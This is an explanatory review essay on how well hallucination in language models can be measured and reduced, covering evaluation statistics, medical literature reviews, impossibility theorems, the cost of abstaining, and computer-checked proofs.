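A test with no failures can only put an upper limit on a system's failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a researcher can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 answers without a failure, that limit is about 1%. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and if any trial fails, the researcher needs more.

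In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked each model once for his own biography, which he could check from personal knowledge. Thirteen models made no errors, and he concluded that effective techniques against hallucination exist. But after one trial without a failure, the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still 95%, so one error-free biography is very weak evidence that a model is reliable. Some of the 13 may also have avoided errors by writing little; one of them, gpt-5-nano, gave the shortest reply of all. Because Monperrus compared finished models, even thousands of questions would not have let him identify a successful technique.

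Monperrus also tested five models as judges, giving each a list of the known false statements to look for. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that were correct with the share of errors found, ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.93 for Gemini 3 Pro. Finding errors that nobody has listed is harder, so even the best model would probably score lower in ordinary use.

### What reviews of the research found

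Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 benchmarks published at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024 for construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers language models in general and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, so it can't show whether developers' own hallucination tests are better or worse.

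Medicine has the most direct reviews of methods against hallucination. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies published between January 2019 and April 2025 and rated 11 as high quality, 26 as moderate and 7 as low. Common weaknesses were small test sets, a lack of clinical validation and too few comparisons with established benchmarks. Basu and Huynh could not combine the results into one estimate because the studies' designs and measures differed too much. Earlier reviewers of medical retrieval had the same problem.

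They do give a range for each method, including 30% to 50% fewer hallucinations with retrieval and 15% to 25% fewer with specialised training. These figures are less comparable than they look, since most of the studies gave qualitative assessments. The figure for human review is especially doubtful. The summary table lists 85% to 95% as the reduction in hallucinations, but the text gives the same numbers as the accuracy of the reviewed answers. Raising accuracy from 80% to 90%, for example, would cut errors by only half.

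*Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) covers more recent work, up to July 2026. It started with 2,051 records and kept 21, only five of which were empirical studies. The rest were reviews, conceptual papers and opinion pieces. All five empirical studies got full marks on the quality checklist, although one used just 150 questions and another a small set of pharmacy cases. A study can get full marks on such a checklist for following a suitable procedure even if its sample is too small to settle the question.

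The two reviews appear to treat the same paper differently. Basu and Huynh cite Gadiko as having demonstrated that retrieval reduces one type of hallucination. Heydari and Alavi class Gadiko's 2024 paper, which uses the same three-part classification of hallucinations, as theory or opinion with limited detail on methods. If both reviews cite the same paper, Basu and Huynh presented a proposal as a finding.

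Neighbouring fields have similar gaps. *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education* reviews 39 studies of simulated patients for training doctors, of which only 25% to 30% made an explicit controlled comparison. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), researchers who study hallucinations in code have no standard terms, so a search can miss relevant work.

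*The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (Jarzębowicz, Przybyłek and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 earlier reviews and research agendas. Eighteen of them list hallucination as a challenge, and five list a lack of evidence and validation. Those five scored between 0.4 and 1.0 out of 1 for quality. Some researchers are therefore concerned about this gap, but the number of papers that mention it doesn't measure how serious it is.

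### Do many imperfect tests add up?

Many imperfect studies can still be good evidence if their results agree. If a method were useless, and each of ten independent studies were equally likely to favour it or not, all ten would favour it only about once in 1,000 times. This argument works only if the studies have different flaws.

Studies of hallucination share some flaws. Many use similar small models and similar judges, and reviews often count the same studies. MMed-RAG, a retrieval system for medical images, appears in both medical reviews. Suppose shared flaws made the ten studies only as informative as three independent ones, each with an even chance of favouring a useless method. All of them would then favour it one time in eight. Researchers may also be less likely to publish failures than successes, although they have published poor results for debate and self-criticism.

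Agreement is most convincing when the tests differ and the effects are large. Rewarding abstention has reduced wrong answers with several training methods, models and question sets. Some studies graded short answers against references, while others checked long answers claim by claim. On HalluHard's research questions, search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's hallucinations far more than the judge's errors could explain. This result and the tests of legal tools support the claim that retrieval can prevent many errors.

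The argument is weaker for the exact size of an effect, small differences between methods, or the performance of next year's models. Averaging more studies reduces random error but not bias that the studies share. If every study used a judge that marked 15% of correct answers as wrong, averaging a hundred of them would give a precise but wrong estimate. The re-evaluations of hallucination detectors found this kind of shared bias in how earlier studies had graded answers.

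## Can any method eliminate hallucinations?

A system can avoid hallucinations completely if it declines every question it can't answer from a checked source. No known method eliminates hallucinations in a system that still answers the open-ended questions people ask chatbots. Several researchers have proved that hallucinations are unavoidable under certain conditions. Most of these theorems show only that some errors must occur, and none rules out a useful assistant that rarely makes mistakes.

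### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern. A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from what it has learned about other people. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) call facts like birthdays arbitrary and prove that a base model should get them wrong at about the rate at which such facts appear exactly once in its training data.

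The proof uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. If someone removes one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include the birthday it gives for that person. The next birthday statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the training text. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

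A base model learns to imitate the source of its training text, so about 20% of the birthdays it writes should also be missing from that text. It can only guess those dates, and a random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, so it should get about 20% of birthdays wrong even if every statement in its training data is true.

A later version of the theorem, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, covers answers to questions and allows for training data that includes "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, the error rate is at least

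s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20%, E is 364 and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is 7.7% with a million training examples and 18.9% with a billion. The familiar 20% is therefore an approximation for very large datasets.

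In these theorems, a model is "calibrated" if it writes each kind of statement about as often as the source text does. A model that says "I don't know" instead of guessing birthdays is badly calibrated in this sense, even if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. The first stage of training pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards accurate predictions of the text. Later training can move the model away from it, so the bound applies to base models rather than to finished assistants. Kalai and Vempala warned readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable.

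The theorem also doesn't explain why a model would invent references, since a published paper usually appears in several places, such as its journal's website, other papers' reference lists and the researcher's own page. Kalai and Vempala suggested that other causes, such as limited model capacity, might explain fake references and that better designs might reduce them. Fake references have nearly disappeared from leading models' short literature reviews, which fits that view.

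*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship in experiments. The general direction of the relationship held, but its strength varied with the model and the data, so the share of facts seen once doesn't precisely predict how often a model will hallucinate. Deliberately making a model less calibrated reduced its hallucinations.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that a model that keeps making claims that were not in its training data will hallucinate with high probability even if it isn't calibrated, and that more training data alone doesn't solve the problem. Their proof assumes that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays, but it doesn't hold for statements a model could work out from its training data, such as a sum or the conclusion of an argument.

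### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues also linked errors in writing to errors in a simpler task, telling valid statements from false ones. Suppose a tester mixes equal numbers of valid statements and random false ones, then uses a base model to sort them. The model accepts a statement if its probability of writing that statement is above 1/E, where E is now the number of possible false statements. If V is the number of valid ones, then

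error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ.

For example, a model that knows nothing about a person's birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It misjudges all the valid statements and none of the false ones, which makes its sorting error 50%. The bound on its writing error is 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches how often a random guess at a birthday is wrong.

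The bound is useful only if the model is nearly calibrated and false statements far outnumber valid ones. On a true-or-false question, V/E is 1 and the bound is almost uninformative, so the researchers proved a separate result for multiple-choice questions. The theorem also assumes error-free training data, but real data contains mistakes, which would probably raise a base model's error rate.

A model can also sort badly because it represents the problem poorly, and developers can fix such errors. In the 2025 version of the paper, OpenAI reported that DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials. The model reads text in chunks such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

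### Questions built to defeat a model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the broadest claim. It argues that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its design, training data or prompt. The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

The table shows the start of two hypothetical lists, one of every model in some large class and one of every possible question. The answers are invented.

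| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Answer defined as correct | no | yes | no |

The proof defines the correct answer to each question as the opposite of the answer in bold. Model 1 is then wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on, so every model makes at least one error. If questions can have more than two answers, the correct answer to question 100 can differ from the answers of all the first 100 models, and likewise for every other question. Model 100 is then wrong on question 100 and every later question, so it makes infinitely many errors.

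The mathematics is sound, but it has little bearing on ordinary questions. Answers count as correct only because the proof defines them to contradict the models, and nothing suggests that questions about medicine or law work this way. The correct answers also depend on which models are on the list. A computer program can calculate every answer Xu and colleagues construct, so some program outside the list gets them all right.

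Xu and colleagues also give more natural examples. A model asked to list every 40-letter sequence of As and Bs would have to write more than a trillion sequences, which no current model has time to do. But it could respond that the list is too long to write instead of giving an incomplete one.

They also acknowledge two exceptions. A model that never answers never hallucinates, and the main theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information about the correct answers from outside its training, for example from a database. Most methods developers rely on for factual accuracy, including web search, fall under the second exception. Xu and colleagues think such methods could work, but consider it an open question how well they scale to real tasks.

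### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

A similar proof in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) doesn't support the paper's conclusion that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", because a model can fail on infinitely many questions that almost nobody asks. Suppose half of all requests are for question 1, a quarter for question 2, an eighth for question 3 and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 correctly fails on infinitely many questions, but on fewer than one request in a million.

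Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved a formal version of this point in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*: with enough good data, some training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired. Their method memorises the answers to short questions and returns a blank for any question not in its training data. With enough examples, that data almost certainly includes nearly every short question, and very long questions are too rare to matter.

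This answers the diagonal argument, but it isn't a practical plan. Every training answer must be acceptable, and the training questions must come from the same distribution as users' questions. The amount of data needed also grows exponentially with the length of the questions. Letters and spaces alone can form about 4 × 10²⁸ different 20-character strings. Suzuki and colleagues accept that the data requirement can be huge, but expect realistic assumptions about language to reduce it. They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, developers should attribute them to the data or the algorithm, not to a law of computation.

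*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) accepts that a model could avoid many of the supposedly inevitable errors by saying "I don't know". It argues instead that hallucination is inevitable in an open world, where a model keeps meeting situations its training didn't cover. This argument is closer to the problem developers face than the diagonal argument is, but it doesn't give an error rate either.

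Other theorists study algorithms that are given more and more valid examples from an unknown collection and must keep producing new valid ones. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allowed such an algorithm to keep making errors forever, as long as the errors became ever rarer. For example, an algorithm that errs only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 100 errors in its first 10,000 steps (1%) and 1,000 in its first million (0.1%). They proved that algorithms allowed to err in this way can handle some collections that no algorithm can handle if it must eventually stop making errors.

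*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) similarly finds that an algorithm can produce a wider range of valid text if it occasionally hallucinates. Both results concern abstract algorithms rather than chatbots, and the unavoidable errors in both can be extremely rare.

### What abstaining costs

In its 2025 paper, OpenAI described a simple system that never hallucinates. It has a database of questions and answers, with questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, so is every answer. This refutes the claim that all AI systems must hallucinate, but the system can't explain a contract or suggest what might be causing a cough.

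Real models are expected to answer far more questions, and a model with limited memory can't store every fact exactly. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, worked out how much memory a model needs to accept true claims and reject false ones when the facts follow no pattern and false claims vastly outnumber true ones. If it accepts a share a of true claims and a share e of false ones, it needs at least

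a log₂(a/e) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − e))

bits of memory per fact. The table gives some values calculated from this formula.

| True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Memory needed per fact |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 6.6 bits |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10.0 bits |
| 80% | 1% | 4.6 bits |
| 80% | 0.17% | 6.6 bits |

With 6.6 bits of memory per fact, a model can cut the share of false claims it accepts from 1% to 0.17%, but only by rejecting a fifth of the true ones. Changing the confidence threshold can lower either error rate, but not both at once. As the number of plausible false claims grows, the memory needed to accept none of them grows without limit, unless the model rejects every claim.

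The theory also predicts that the most memory-efficient model gives some false claims the same high confidence as true ones, so no confidence threshold could separate them. In experiments, small models trained on 15,145 random strings of letters gave some false strings about as much confidence as real ones. Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 made-up ID numbers or real book numbers (ISBNs). Its results came within 14% to 22% of the theoretical minimum for its error rates.

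This is good evidence for a trade-off, but it doesn't show that large models must make many errors. The small models stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a trillion parameters could hold about 100 billion facts while accepting only one false claim in a million. Real models have much less room for facts because they also use their parameters for language and reasoning. Guo and Li argue that training gives priority to these other uses. Retrieval eases the limit because the facts are stored in documents instead of the model's parameters.

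A model that has to answer from training alone is limited by both its memory and gaps in its training data. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) combines the errors from these two sources. For example, if the training data covers 90% of the birthdays in a test, a model that remembers all of those but has to guess the rest still gets about 10% of the questions wrong.

Kalai and colleagues measured how many correct answers four leading models from 2025 lost by abstaining, using the short factual questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer; otherwise it abstained. The error rates below are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

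| Share of all questions | Right, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | ≈ 28% | ≈ 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | ≈ 44% | ≈ 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | ≈ 47% | ≈ 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | ≈ 30% | ≈ 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also removed some right answers from every model, from 3% of all questions for Claude to 13% for Grok. Among the answers that passed the check, about 13% of Gemini's and 37% of Claude's were still wrong.

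### Why current methods still let errors through

One practical reason developers' methods fail to eliminate hallucinations is that people ask open-ended questions, for which nobody could prepare a complete list of checked answers. Some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. OpenAI argues that accuracy will therefore never reach 100%, however large models become or however well they search. A model can avoid an error on such a question only by declining to answer.

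Current models often don't recognise this. In another part of their experiment, Kalai and colleagues told the four models how much credit they would get for abstaining. When the credit was equivalent to losing three or nine points for each wrong answer, all four models without the consistency check scored lower than a system that declined every question. They could have abstained, but they overestimated how often they were right.

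Outside sources help only if they exist and are correct. Grounding errors are easier to fix, since the model is given the document. Kalai and Vempala point out that there is no clear statistical reason for these errors, because a system could compare each claim with the document and remove those that don't match. But today's checkers aren't accurate enough to do this reliably.

Users also pressure developers to make models answer. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, cites experiments from 2024 in which many people preferred confident or unmarked falsehoods to an admission of ignorance. A developer who makes a model more cautious may therefore lose customers to a competitor whose model guesses. The right amount of caution also depends on how the model is used, and Kalai and colleagues note that users rarely say how confident they need the model to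 be.

Better sources, training and checks could reduce all of these problems. Even then, a developer would need very many trials to show that errors had become rare enough for high-risk use.

### Computer-checked proofs

In mathematics, software can catch errors with near certainty. A person or model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps, and rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

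A model that writes 999 faulty proofs and one correct one can still be useful, because the system checks each proof and can discard the faulty ones before anyone sees them. A less reliable model takes longer to find a proof, or never finds one, but a proof that passes the check is just as sound.

The kernel could still contain a bug, though its small size makes it easier to inspect. A more likely problem is that the formal theorem doesn't match the user's question. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A theorem that uses these operations can have a correct proof but mean something different from what a mathematician intended. The kernel also doesn't check the plain-English explanation that a model adds to its proof.

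Formal checking doesn't guarantee an answer either. Imamura considers systems that may answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether a statement is provable. In a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, no program can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, and always finish. A program that never errs must therefore abstain on some questions that have a definite answer.

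This limit does not apply to simpler systems, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a program can in principle settle every statement. Xu and colleagues nevertheless list this kind of arithmetic among the problems on which language models will hallucinate, because the time needed grows extremely fast with the length of the statement. A program with a time limit can avoid such errors by abstaining when time runs out.

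Most questions have no comparable checker because their answers don't follow from axioms. To verify a birthday, a program has to find a record, which may be missing or wrong. Whether a summary is fair or a treatment suits a particular patient depends on judgements that nobody has fully written down as rules.

Software is an intermediate case. A proof checker can confirm that a program meets a formal specification, but someone has to write the specification and make sure it describes what users need. Most software has only tests, which are a much weaker check.
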